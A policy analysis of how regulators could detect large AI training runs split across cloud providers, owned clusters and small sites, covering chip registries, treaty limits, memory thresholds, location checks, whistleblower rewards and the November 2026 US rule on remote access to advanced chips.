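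In an ordinary parallel split, by contrast, the transfer fee alone could be prohibitive. If each site sent 2 terabytes after every one of a million steps, it would pay about $180 million at the same price, and the five sites together would pay more than four times the cost of the chips. Exchanging data only every 500 steps would cut each site's fee to $360,000. Low-communication training therefore removes a financial obstacle as well as a technical one, at least where providers charge these rates.

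The main advantage left to a parallel split is that each provider has to supply only a fifth as many chips.

### Data exchange as evidence of a parallel split

Seferis and Fist argue that any outside exchange of data would look suspicious. This is convincing for ordinary data parallelism, because few other customers would send terabytes every few seconds for months. It is less convincing for low-communication training, which Kryś and co-authors think makes parallel structuring "significantly more feasible than before". They point out that INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and they think a developer could probably disguise the pattern, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try.

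The Covenant-72B run can be used to roughly check how much data a provider would see. It had about 5,500 rounds, so a participant present throughout would have uploaded about 11 terabytes, or 140 gigabytes a day. Ordinary training would have sent about 24,000 terabytes in the same number of steps. This reduction, a factor of about 2,000, is twice the one that Seferis and Fist considered.

Downloads were larger than uploads because each participant had to fetch the updates of all the others, about 170 terabytes over the run. A detector with a threshold of 24 terabytes, one thousandth of the ordinary traffic, would miss the uploads but detect the downloads, which is a reason to count traffic in both directions. With only two sites, however, each would download no more than the other uploaded.

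Even if the traffic proves nothing, a provider could reasonably ask why a job the customer described as self-contained keeps receiving data from another cloud. It would have less reason to ask if the customer trained the model at one provider after another, because the only traffic between providers would be one 12-terabyte copy every 20 days.

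## Registering small clusters and older chips that developers own

Even if all five providers pool their records, those records will not include the 4 × 10^25 operations that the customer in the earlier example performs on its own chips. Ansari rates providers' billing and usage data as ready for regulators to use today, but says the data do not cover computing on a company's own premises. To learn about that part of the run, a regulator first has to know which chips the developer owns.

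A register of chips lets the regulator calculate an upper limit on the computation a developer's own hardware could have done, but not the actual amount. The owned part of the run takes about 11,700 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation. Running continuously at peak speed, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in that time. A regulator who sees them in the register therefore knows that the developer's total may be well above what the providers reported, and can ask for the logs. Deciding how small a cluster the register should cover is harder, since a developer could also keep its chips at many separate sites.

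### A treaty limit of 16 H100-equivalents

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty, led by the United States and China, with an unusually low limit on training. It would ban training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the example run, and require approval above 10^22. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities.

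Under the draft, every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Each government submits a register of the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and updates it at least every 90 days. That interval is almost as long as the example run, so the draft also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them into larger facilities and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do.

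The limit of 16 follows from the training thresholds. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, the banned amount. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, they would need five years to reach the banned amount. Scher and colleagues also chose a limit that few private individuals would reach, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They consider lowering it to eight, but expect even clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find.

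Their timetable starts with the clusters that could break the ban soonest:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The treaty text is stricter and gives governments 120 days to register everything. The two-year timetable looks more realistic for the smallest clusters, because satellites and power meters are of little use at that size. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, not counting their servers and cooling.

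Under the draft, a developer could not lawfully avoid the limit by dividing its chips among small sites. The draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to run workloads together. The last condition covers several small sites that train one model over ordinary internet connections. The draft also forbids owners from breaking up clusters or rotating chips among sites to escape monitoring. Violations would be hard to detect because nobody declares a site that appears to be below the limit, so the authorities must discover by other means that it belongs to a larger network.

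Rahman simulated such networks and found that small clusters could together pass the existing thresholds. The hardware would cost $1.6 million for 10^24 operations, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The costs at the top of this range are very uncertain because the simulation extrapolates far beyond published experiments. Its main efficiency factors come from tests with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and Rahman extends them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies.

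Even if the simulation is right, training across small clusters would produce a worse model than an ordinary run with the same number of operations. Rahman estimates that 10^26 operations spread this way would give the quality of an ordinary run of about 2.1 × 10^25. A developer who can rent chips openly has no reason to accept this loss, since renting chips for an ordinary 10^26 run would cost about $210 million at the price assumed earlier. The problem would become serious only if rules were so strict that a developer would pay many times more to train in secret.

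### Older chips under each unit

Many of the chips a register would have to cover are several years old. An A100 has about 32% of an H100's TPP, so a developer needs about 3.2 A100s to match each H100. Those A100s use about 1.8 times as much power, at Nvidia's ratings of 400 watts per A100 and 700 watts per H100.

The table compares two ways to complete the owned hardware's 4 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. It assumes 40% utilisation and the 80 GB version of each chip.

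| Unit | On H100s | On A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Chips | 11,700 | 37,100 |
| Chip-hours | 28 million | 89 million |
| Aggregate TPP | 185 million | 185 million |
| H100-equivalents | 11,700 | 11,700 |
| Power of the chips | 8.2 megawatts | 14.8 megawatts |
| Accelerator memory | 940 terabytes | 2,970 terabytes |

A limit on the number of chips or chip-hours would apply to the owner of the A100s first, even though both developers do the same work. Limits in TPP or H100-equivalents treat them alike, and a register that uses either unit can add old and new chips together. However, these units understate what newer chips can do at low precision. An H100 can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the A100 does not support, and it then performs up to twice as many operations per second with the same TPP. Scher and colleagues account for this in their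 training thresholds by counting the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

The last row shows a much larger difference between old and new chips. Fifty A100s with 80 GB each amount to 15.8 H100-equivalents, just under the treaty limit, but they hold 4,000 GB of memory, compared with 1,280 GB for sixteen H100s.

### A limit on accelerator memory

Accelerator memory is the fast memory beside a chip's processor. During training it holds the model's weights and the optimiser's data, which together take 12 bytes per parameter, as in the full checkpoint described earlier. At that rate, 1,280 GB can hold at most 107 billion parameters and 4,000 GB at most 333 billion. The practical maximum is lower because temporary data produced during training also takes up memory. If a site has too little memory for the whole model, the model has to be split across several sites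 that constantly exchange intermediate results, which is slow over the internet.

Rahman therefore proposed that a cluster should count as large if it exceeds 16 H100s in either capacity or memory. The May 2026 version of the treaty includes this test in its definition of a covered cluster and sets the memory limit at 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s. The article on registration still describes clusters by capacity alone, and negotiators would have to correct that before the memory limit could work reliably.

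Rahman estimates that the memory limit reduces the largest model one unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer who wanted a model of the same quality would need about five times as many sites, and illicitly training a 10^25-operation model would cost about 50% more, or roughly $15 million on top of the $31 million above. A developer already willing to spend $31 million might well accept the increase. The additional sites are probably the greater deterrent, since each one needs a building, equipment and people who may talk. Both estimates come from the same simulation and share its uncertainty.

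Rahman rates the burden on others as low, arguing that research workstations with four to eight chips and servers with 640 GB of memory fall well below the limit. This is true of clusters built from H100s. The picture changes with newer chips:

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Memory | Above which limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1,280 GB | Neither |
| 50 A100s (80 GB) | 15.8 | 4,000 GB | Memory |
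| 16 H200s | 16 | 2,256 GB | Memory |
| 8 B200s | 18 | 1,536 GB | Both |

A laboratory with two eight-chip servers would have to register them if they contained H200s, but not if they contained H100s. A single server with eight B200s exceeds both limits, so each participant in Covenant-72B, who needed at least that much hardware, would have had to register. As more laboratories replace their H100s with newer chips, a fixed limit will cover more ordinary research.

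The definition of memory also affects the burden. Rahman uses the term for the high-bandwidth memory of AI chips and expects rendering farms to be exempt because their graphics cards use a different kind. The treaty text refers to accelerator memory in general and lets authorities count hardware that can be effectively repurposed for AI. A broad reading would cover 54 gaming cards with 24 GB each. Specifying high-bandwidth memory in the text would prevent this.

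### Chip registries and purchase records

The memory limit is one of six countermeasures that Rahman rates. Rahman bases the ratings on informed judgement rather than trials or measured detection rates.

| Measure | Effect against private actors | Effect against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
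| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

Rahman recommends the first four. Monitoring traffic fails because determined developers could make training hard to recognise. Speed caps would have to apply to ordinary households.

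A registry is especially useful against divided training because training at many small sites is inefficient and takes more chips in total. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how one could work. Monitors would count chips at the factories where they are made. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips. Each company that handles the chips would pass responsibility for them to the next, so the last recorded holder would be accountable for any that disappeared. The registry would link each chip's permanent identification number to its final owner, who would have to report any later sale or damage.

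With such records, a regulator can look for missing chips without first finding the building they are in:

unexplained capacity = capacity bought − capacity registered − capacity resold − capacity destroyed.

Suppose a developer bought 11,700 H100s, registered 8,000 and can prove it resold 1,000. The other 2,700 could perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation, which is nearly the EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold. The regulator would have good reason to ask where those chips are, even if no site held more than 16 of them.

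This works poorly for chips that left the factory before the registry existed. Shavit notes that owners already had hundreds of thousands of them in 2023 and that governments might be unable to locate some. The system cannot rule out a secret run small enough to fit on these unrecorded chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China alone. Even 100,000 of them, gathered in one place and running at 40% utilisation, could complete the example run in 29 days. Developers can also mix chip types in one run, so they could supplement new chips with old, unrecorded ones.

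Sales records from chip and server makers can show part of this history. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of these records, but they consider such tracking within a country unreliable for clusters of 100 chips or fewer. For future sales, they ask governments in their draft only to make reasonable efforts to notice new clusters. They decided against registering every loose chip because they expect few to remain once the clusters are registered.

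A sales record also names only the buyer, who may be acting for somebody else. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quotes a letter from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China. According to the letter, the Chinese company Huawei used a front company, Sophgo, to obtain millions of AI processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2023 and 2024. The deception thus occurred at the factory, where Shavit's registry would begin. A registry would need the beneficial ownership checks that Egan and Heim proposed for cloud customers.

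### Location checks

An owner can give a false address, so Rahman combines the registry with checks that the chips themselves answer. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light,

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2.

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from it. Replies to several servers narrow down the chip's location. If many chips stop replying at once, the authorities have a reason to investigate.

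Rahman suggests that such checks would let the authorities track down the individual sites. That seems optimistic, because the checks estimate a chip's location from the delay in its reply. Even a one-millisecond reply only places the chip within a radius of 150 kilometres. That can be enough to identify the country, but not to determine whether 16 chips or 160 share a building. The checks also need suitable firmware. Scher and colleagues point out that current chips lack it and that owners could decline to install an update.

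US lawmakers want location checks mainly to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are, through inspections, company declarations or location signals. Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Yet Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's own staff had told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia never put this in writing. But according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, Nvidia later announced that certain cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its tracking technology, which suggests that the method is workable on at least some chips.

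Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress still had to pass. The bill would do little to complete the count of a developer's compute. The March 2026 version covers only chips that go to a foreign country or change hands within one, so it excludes a US developer's domestic clusters. It is meant to detect chips in forbidden places and would not limit which models owners train on chips in permitted places.

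A meter on the chip would measure the work directly. Ansari says this idea still needs research and development, and he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years for enough chips to have it. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner who controls the machine could tamper with them.

### Whistleblowers and inspections

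Rewards for whistleblowers need no new hardware, so they can help with old chips immediately. Rahman rates them highly as a tool against private developers because operating many sites takes many people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them might report it. The rewards would follow the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties.

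The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would apply the same percentages to illegal chip exports. According to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, it would also protect employees from retaliation and require the government to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The House had not yet voted on it. An employee who reported an undeclared training cluster would receive nothing under the bill unless someone had also broken export law. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training. Its appeal would depend on the size of the fines. A maximum fine of $1 million, as in California's SB 53, would yield a reward of at most $300,000.

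Researchers disagree about whether whistleblowers can expose governments. Rahman rates them low because one country's programme cannot easily reach insiders in another country's secret project. Scher and colleagues rate them very useful for international verification but only somewhat useful for domestic verification. Scher and colleagues assume that fear of advanced AI is widespread enough to produce a treaty, so even carefully chosen staff might feel a duty to speak out. Until such a treaty exists, Rahman's rating is the safer guide.

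Inspections can confirm a tip or a gap in the purchase records. Rahman cites the visits that the United States and Russia made to each other's nuclear sites, up to 18 a year, as a precedent. Their value against small clusters depends on how many there are to find. If inspectors choose places at random from a list of suspicious premises, then

chance of finding at least one cluster = 1 − (1 − share of premises with a cluster)^number of inspections.

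If the list has 1,000 addresses and 20 contain an undeclared cluster, 18 inspections have about a 30% chance of finding one. If the memory limit forces the developer to use 100 sites, the chance rises to 85%. The best argument for the limit is that it makes every other search more productive, but this assumes that the sites are on the list. Scher and colleagues also consider inspections unreliable for clusters near 16 H100-equivalents.

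Inspections also need to be hard to predict. The Chip Security Act lists "periodic" audits as one option, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could remove chips before a predictable visit. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors visit at short notice for the same reason. Rahman adds that inspectors should visit all suspected sites at the same time, because modern training methods can continue a run when one site drops out.

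An inspector who finds the chips still does not know how many operations they performed. Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights in their memory, which inspectors could compare with the developer's training records. Many older chips lack the security features to do this reliably, so inspectors would have to rely on the developer's own logs and the electricity bill for those chips.

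## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

A register of the chips a developer owns does not cover the chips that Chinese developers have rented abroad because they cannot legally buy Nvidia's best ones. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has limited how much computing capacity a foreign data center may supply to Chinese developers without a licence. The limit applies to the combined capacity of sites that work together. Unlike the reporting proposals of 2023 and 2024, this rule is in force.

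### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication and the agency can still revise it after reading public comments. The agency's stated aim, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting computing in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

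The central provision applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips, ships them between foreign countries or transfers them within one. They need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data center that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Katten lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Morrison Foerster notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. The agency decides on applications case by case.

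The licensing duty falls first on the seller of the chips, but it can later apply to the data center that operates them. Suppose a data center in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company. The agency treats this change of use as a transfer, so the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. A customer that only rents computing does not need one. Data centers that already supplied such amounts before the rule must have a licence, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

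The rule covers AI chips and servers in categories 3A090 and 4A090 of the US control list, along with related software and technology. Export law normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of US parts, but a seller who knows about the restricted use cannot rely on that exemption. Such a seller therefore cannot avoid the rule by installing Nvidia chips in a foreign-made server.

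Recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show users of shops and social media, are exempt if the computing serves no other purpose and the supplier files details with the agency. Katten says systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. The exemption gives customers a reason to mislabel their work. A company with 15 million TPP that declared 4 million as recommender computing would be left with 11 million, and the operator would need some way to classify workloads to check the claim. Katten also points to a passage in the preamble that seems to require a licence for recommender systems after 90 days, although the rule's summary exempts them without a time limit.

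### Twelve million TPP in hardware

The National Law Review (2026) converted the threshold into numbers of chips, which the agency had not done. The table adds a figure for the older A100, calculated in the same way.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
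| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack with 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A cluster of 758 H100s draws about one megawatt, assuming the same ratio of chips to power as SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. In its May 2025 guidance, the agency told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, which would hold roughly ten times as many chips. Renting 758 H100s costs about $20 million a year at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, so even a medium-sized company could exceed the rule's threshold.

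The agency justifies a limit on volume by citing the danger of computing power that "can be used for training or running" advanced models. 758 H100s are very few for training a leading model. At 40% utilisation, they perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year, so they would need more than ten years for the 10^26 run. They can still train smaller models or serve finished ones, and the rule covers both.

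The five-way split from the earlier example would not get under a low capacity threshold. In the parallel version, each provider supplies a little over 92 million TPP, almost eight times the threshold. If the customer were a Chinese company and all five data centers were abroad, each would need a licence. To keep each share below the threshold, the company would have to find about 39 unconnected operators.

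TPP has no time component, so on a literal reading, renting 758 H100s for one hour (about $2,300) exceeds the threshold just as a three-year contract does. Customers therefore can't avoid the rule by renting briefly, but operators also have to watch for short peaks in usage by customers who are otherwise small.

### Linked sites, parent companies and intermediaries

The rule measures access at one data center or across linked data centers, because an operator could otherwise avoid it by keeping every building below 12 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes linked data centers as facilities with physical or digital connections that let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Two sites on different continents can therefore count as one, which they could not under the agency's 2023 definition of a supercomputer.

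Law firms disagree on whether the definition of linked sites uses "and" or "or". In Katten's summary, linked sites share resources, balance workloads *or* replicate data. Sites that train one model together hold copies of its weights but don't necessarily move jobs between sites, so if all three activities are required, an operator could argue that they are not linked. If one is enough, ordinary backups between two sites might link them, at least when the sites also work as a unified whole.

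The ultimate-parent test prevents a customer from avoiding the threshold by splitting its computing among subsidiaries in different countries. If a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary rents 7 million TPP and its Dubai subsidiary rents another 7 million from the same data center, both count as Chinese, and their combined 14 million TPP exceeds the threshold. Operators should already know the test, since guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published in May shows that it also applied to chip shipments.

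The rule is harder to apply when a developer sells a subsidiary. A Chinese developer could turn its Singapore office into an independent company with Chinese shareholders, none of whom has a controlling stake. The new company would have its headquarters in Singapore and no Chinese parent. The agency foresaw such "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to the preamble as quoted in the National Law Review, and expects customer checks to cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies in restricted countries. But although operators must investigate ownership, whether a company is restricted depends on its headquarters and ultimate parent, so the new company might disclose all its Chinese shareholders and still fall outside the rule.

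The rule also applies when a restricted company pays somebody else to do the training, because it covers computing supplied "to or for" the company. The preamble's three examples are customers from other countries that train models for a restricted company, take part in training them, or provide models to it. If a Chinese company rents 8 million TPP from a data center and hires a Korean contractor that uses another 8 million there to train the same model, the data center supplies 16 million TPP to or for the Chinese company.

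The third example, providing models, may cover much more than divided training. A European company that serves its chatbot from 5,000 H100s might have a few Chinese business customers, whose requests make up a small part of the traffic but may run on any of the chips. The service would exceed the threshold several times over if the operator had to count all the capacity available to those customers. To count only the share that answered their requests, the operator would need usage records from the European company.

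### What chip sellers must find out

Most data center operators don't know who their customers' customers are, and chip sellers know even less. The rule gives sellers a strong reason to find out. To show that they didn't know of a restricted use, sellers must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers and their owners, and be able to pass it on to the agency. If the data center can't or won't provide this information, the agency presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

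US export law usually treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. The presumption also removes the advantage of not asking. In a customer-check scheme without such a presumption, a provider that collected little information would have little to report. Under this rule, a data center that keeps its customers' identities secret may be unable to buy chips.

This gives a few sellers information about many data centers. Nvidia could learn, for example, that eight of its buyers all serve the same Chinese company, which no single buyer would know. But the rule does not require sellers to add up amounts across unlinked data centers, or to share the information with competitors, who may have supplied other data centers used by the same company.

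Checks at the time of sale soon become outdated because a data center can take on new customers at any time. A seller that ships without a licence must therefore tell the recipient that a later change to restricted use needs authorisation, according to a separate analysis in the National Law Review (2026). Katten advises operators to write contracts that limit resale and let them audit customers and suspend service, and to treat an opaque reseller as a warning sign. Whether sellers will keep checking after delivery depends largely on how strictly the agency enforces the rule.

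### Two sites at 11 million TPP each

Suppose a Chinese company wants 22 million TPP, about 1,390 H100s, and rents half at each of two foreign sites. Each half, about 695 H100s, is below the threshold.

If both sites belong to the same cloud provider, the full 22 million very probably counts under the rule. Cloud providers usually run their sites on a common network, move jobs between them and store copies of data at more than one, as the definition describes. Common ownership alone does not link two data centers, so an operator whose two buildings shared no network or management software could argue that each supplied only 11 million. But it would have to keep them separate day to day and give up much of the benefit of owning two sites.

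The result changes if the sites belong to two unconnected operators and the company uses them for separate projects, because neither operator exceeds the threshold. The company wouldn't have to lie, since each operator could truthfully record that it is Chinese and uses 11 million TPP. It could also add more operators, because the rule limits what a data center supplies to restricted companies but doesn't cap the total a restricted company obtains.

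Now suppose the company uses the same two operators to train one model in parallel, and its software exchanges updates between their sites throughout the run. At 40% utilisation, the sites would together perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in a year, well above the EU AI Act's threshold. Counting them together would better serve the US rule's purpose, and the words "digitally-linked infrastructure", which the National Law Review quotes, are broad enough to allow it.

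There are also good arguments for a narrower reading. The definition refers to infrastructure that enables data centers to operate together, and here the operators have provided only ordinary internet connections, which every data center has. If the customer's software were enough to link two sites, almost any two data centers in the world could become linked without their operators doing anything. A court or the agency might prefer the narrower reading for that reason.

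Even under the broad reading, a licence is required only if the seller or operator knows about the restricted use. Each operator would have to know, or think it highly probable, that the other site existed and was training the same model. With low-communication training, the traffic between sites may be too small to reveal the connection. An operator that learned of the second site from the customer or a contract would be much more likely to meet this test. The rule is therefore more likely to restrict a company that discloses its plans than one that conceals them.

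The company gains nothing under this rule by training at the two operators in sequence. It never has access to more than 11 million TPP at once, so it could do the same training by staying with the first operator for longer.

In some countries, dividing the work among small data centers does not avoid the licence requirement. The rule requires a licence to ship any quantity of covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the agency sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted. A new operator in Malaysia with only 300 H100s would therefore come to the agency's attention before it had any customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations.

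In the five countries, recipients are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States, but their suppliers must file monthly reports. These list the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports amount to a small registry of chips delivered to US-owned data centers in those countries, but they don't record who rents the chips afterwards.

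### One restricted company or all of them

Three unrelated Chinese companies might each rent 5 million TPP from one data center. The operator needs no licence if the threshold applies to each company separately, but does need one if it applies to all restricted companies together, because the total is 15 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not make clear which reading is correct.

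The wording could mean that computing power is counted for each company separately or for companies together. The preamble describes computing power supplied to "an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country, which suggests a separate count for each company. The rule's summary uses "companies", and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and the National Law Review also use the plural when they describe the provision itself. Katten writes "a company" and advises operators to track computing by customer group. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need a reliable measure across their entire customer base.

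If each company is counted separately, a restricted company could split its use among several shell companies with no common parent on paper, each renting 11 million TPP from the same data center. The operator would need a licence only if it found out that they were acting for one restricted company. Counting all restricted companies together would make such shells pointless, as long as the operator recognised them as restricted. But the operator might then refuse service to a small Chinese customer because other restricted customers' use had brought the total close to the limit. Until the agency clarifies which count applies, operators that want to be safe will count all restricted companies together.

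### Chips below the control list

The treatment of older chips is also uncertain, because some are not on the control list. Nvidia's V100 from 2017 has about 2,000 TPP, too little for category 3A090. A data center of any size with only V100s would fall outside the rule, because shipping them requires no licence under this provision.

How the rule applies to a data center with mixed chip types is less clear. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s and 600 V100s at one site. The H100s have 11.1 million TPP and the V100s 1.2 million, so the total exceeds the 12 million threshold only if both types count. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says aggregate TPP is the sum for "the specified ICs or commodities in the relevant group" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). "Specified" might mean only the controlled chips, which would keep the company below the threshold. It might also mean whatever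 chips the data center makes available.

Older chips on the control list are easier to assess. The A100 is on the list, so a company gains no capacity by renting A100s instead of H100s.

### Customers who use more than half of a data center

A separate control, which dates from October 2023, can require a licence far below 12 million TPP. That control covers advanced chips destined for a third country if they are "for an entity" based in China or another restricted country. The agency now interprets it to include data centers where a restricted company buys the capacity or is the exclusive or primary remote user, which means that it uses more than 50%. For a single company, the amount that triggers a licence is then roughly

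lowest triggering capacity = the smaller of 12 million TPP and half of the data center's capacity.

Half of a data center's capacity equals 12 million TPP when the data center has 24 million TPP, or about 1,516 H100s. In a smaller data center, a company would reach the 50% threshold first. For example, a company that rented 501 chips in a data center of 1,000 H100s would pass 50% with only 7.9 million TPP. In a larger data center, the company would reach 12 million TPP first, and with 10,000 H100s that would take less than 8% of the chips.

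The 50% test limits taking over several small data centers, one of the cheapest ways to split computing. In the earlier example with two unconnected operators, each must have at least 1,390 H100s for the company to use 695 at each without being the main user. But the test does not combine data centers either, so a company using 49% of the computing at each of ten unlinked sites would stay below the threshold at all of them.

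Two restricted companies can also share a site. If each used 400 of the 1,000 H100s in a data center, neither would be the primary user. Their combined 12.7 million TPP would require a licence only if the 12 million threshold applied to all restricted companies together. It is also unclear whether the 50% refers to chips or chip-hours. A company could use fewer than half of the chips but account for more than half of all chip-hours by running them day and night.

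According to the National Law Review, the agency says the 2023 control always had this meaning. Data centers that served Chinese companies, believing it was legal, may therefore have broken the law for three years. Katten says the agency encourages operators of these data centers to report themselves, but the firm recommends speaking to a lawyer first.

### Data centers inside the United States

The new provision does not affect a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. According to the National Law Review, the rule restricts exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. Renting chips installed in a US data center involves none of these. This rule would not prevent a Chinese company from renting 29,000 H100s there for the whole 10^26 run.

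The gap exists because the rule is based on the power to control goods that leave the country, even though the physical location of the chips makes little difference to a remote user. The US government also has other ways to supervise US companies, although the cloud rule proposed in January 2024 did not take effect.

It is unclear how the rule treats linked sites inside and outside the US. If a cloud provider links 11 million TPP in Japan with 11 million in Oregon for a Chinese customer, the Japanese chips may need a licence because the linked total is 22 million. Or the US site may not count, because the provisions on customer checks refer to foreign data centers. In that case, the customer could conveniently use a US site for the part of a training run that exceeds the foreign limit.

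In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as an important step. That description is more accurate than the title, which overstates the rule's effect. Renting a large block of chips from one foreign cloud now requires a licence, but a Chinese company can still rent chips in the United States or from several unlinked operators abroad.

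### The withdrawn allowance of 2025

The rule also formally ended an earlier attempt to limit foreign computing by volume. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide but allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP per year without one. The White House equated this to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which is almost exactly the number of H100s the allowance would cover at 15,832 TPP each.

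The new threshold is less than half as high, but the two numbers measure different things:

| | 2025 allowance | 2026 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 26.9 million TPP | 12 million TPP |
| What counts | Chips delivered to a recipient | Capacity that restricted companies can use |
| Period | One year | No period |
| Unit of aggregation | The recipient | One data center or a group of linked ones |

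Under the annual allowance, a recipient could build up 80.7 million TPP in three years without exceeding the limit. The 2026 threshold does not reset each year, so a data center that supplies a Chinese company with 11 million TPP this year cannot add another 11 million next year without a licence.

A buyer can also get more chips under a per-recipient limit by using several recipients. Four companies acting together could have received 107.6 million TPP in one year, unless the authorities discovered the connection. Under the 2026 rule, splitting purchases this way would not help the four companies if they installed the chips in linked data centers, because the rule counts the capacity offered to restricted companies, not purchases. They would still gain if they kept the data centers unlinked.

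The 2025 allowance can't be judged from experience because the agency never enforced the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but the Trump administration announced that month that it would withdraw the rule.

### Objections to the agency's authority

The most serious legal objection to the rule is that the Bureau of Industry and Security controls goods, software and technology, while computing rented over the internet is a service. The law firm WilmerHale raises this objection in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The agency had advised companies that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Cloud companies have relied on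 this advice for years.

The agency also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export controls. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). A company could argue that the agency's support for the bill shows it had no power to regulate remote access without a new law. The agency could reply that its existing powers were sufficient and that it supported the bill to remove doubt.

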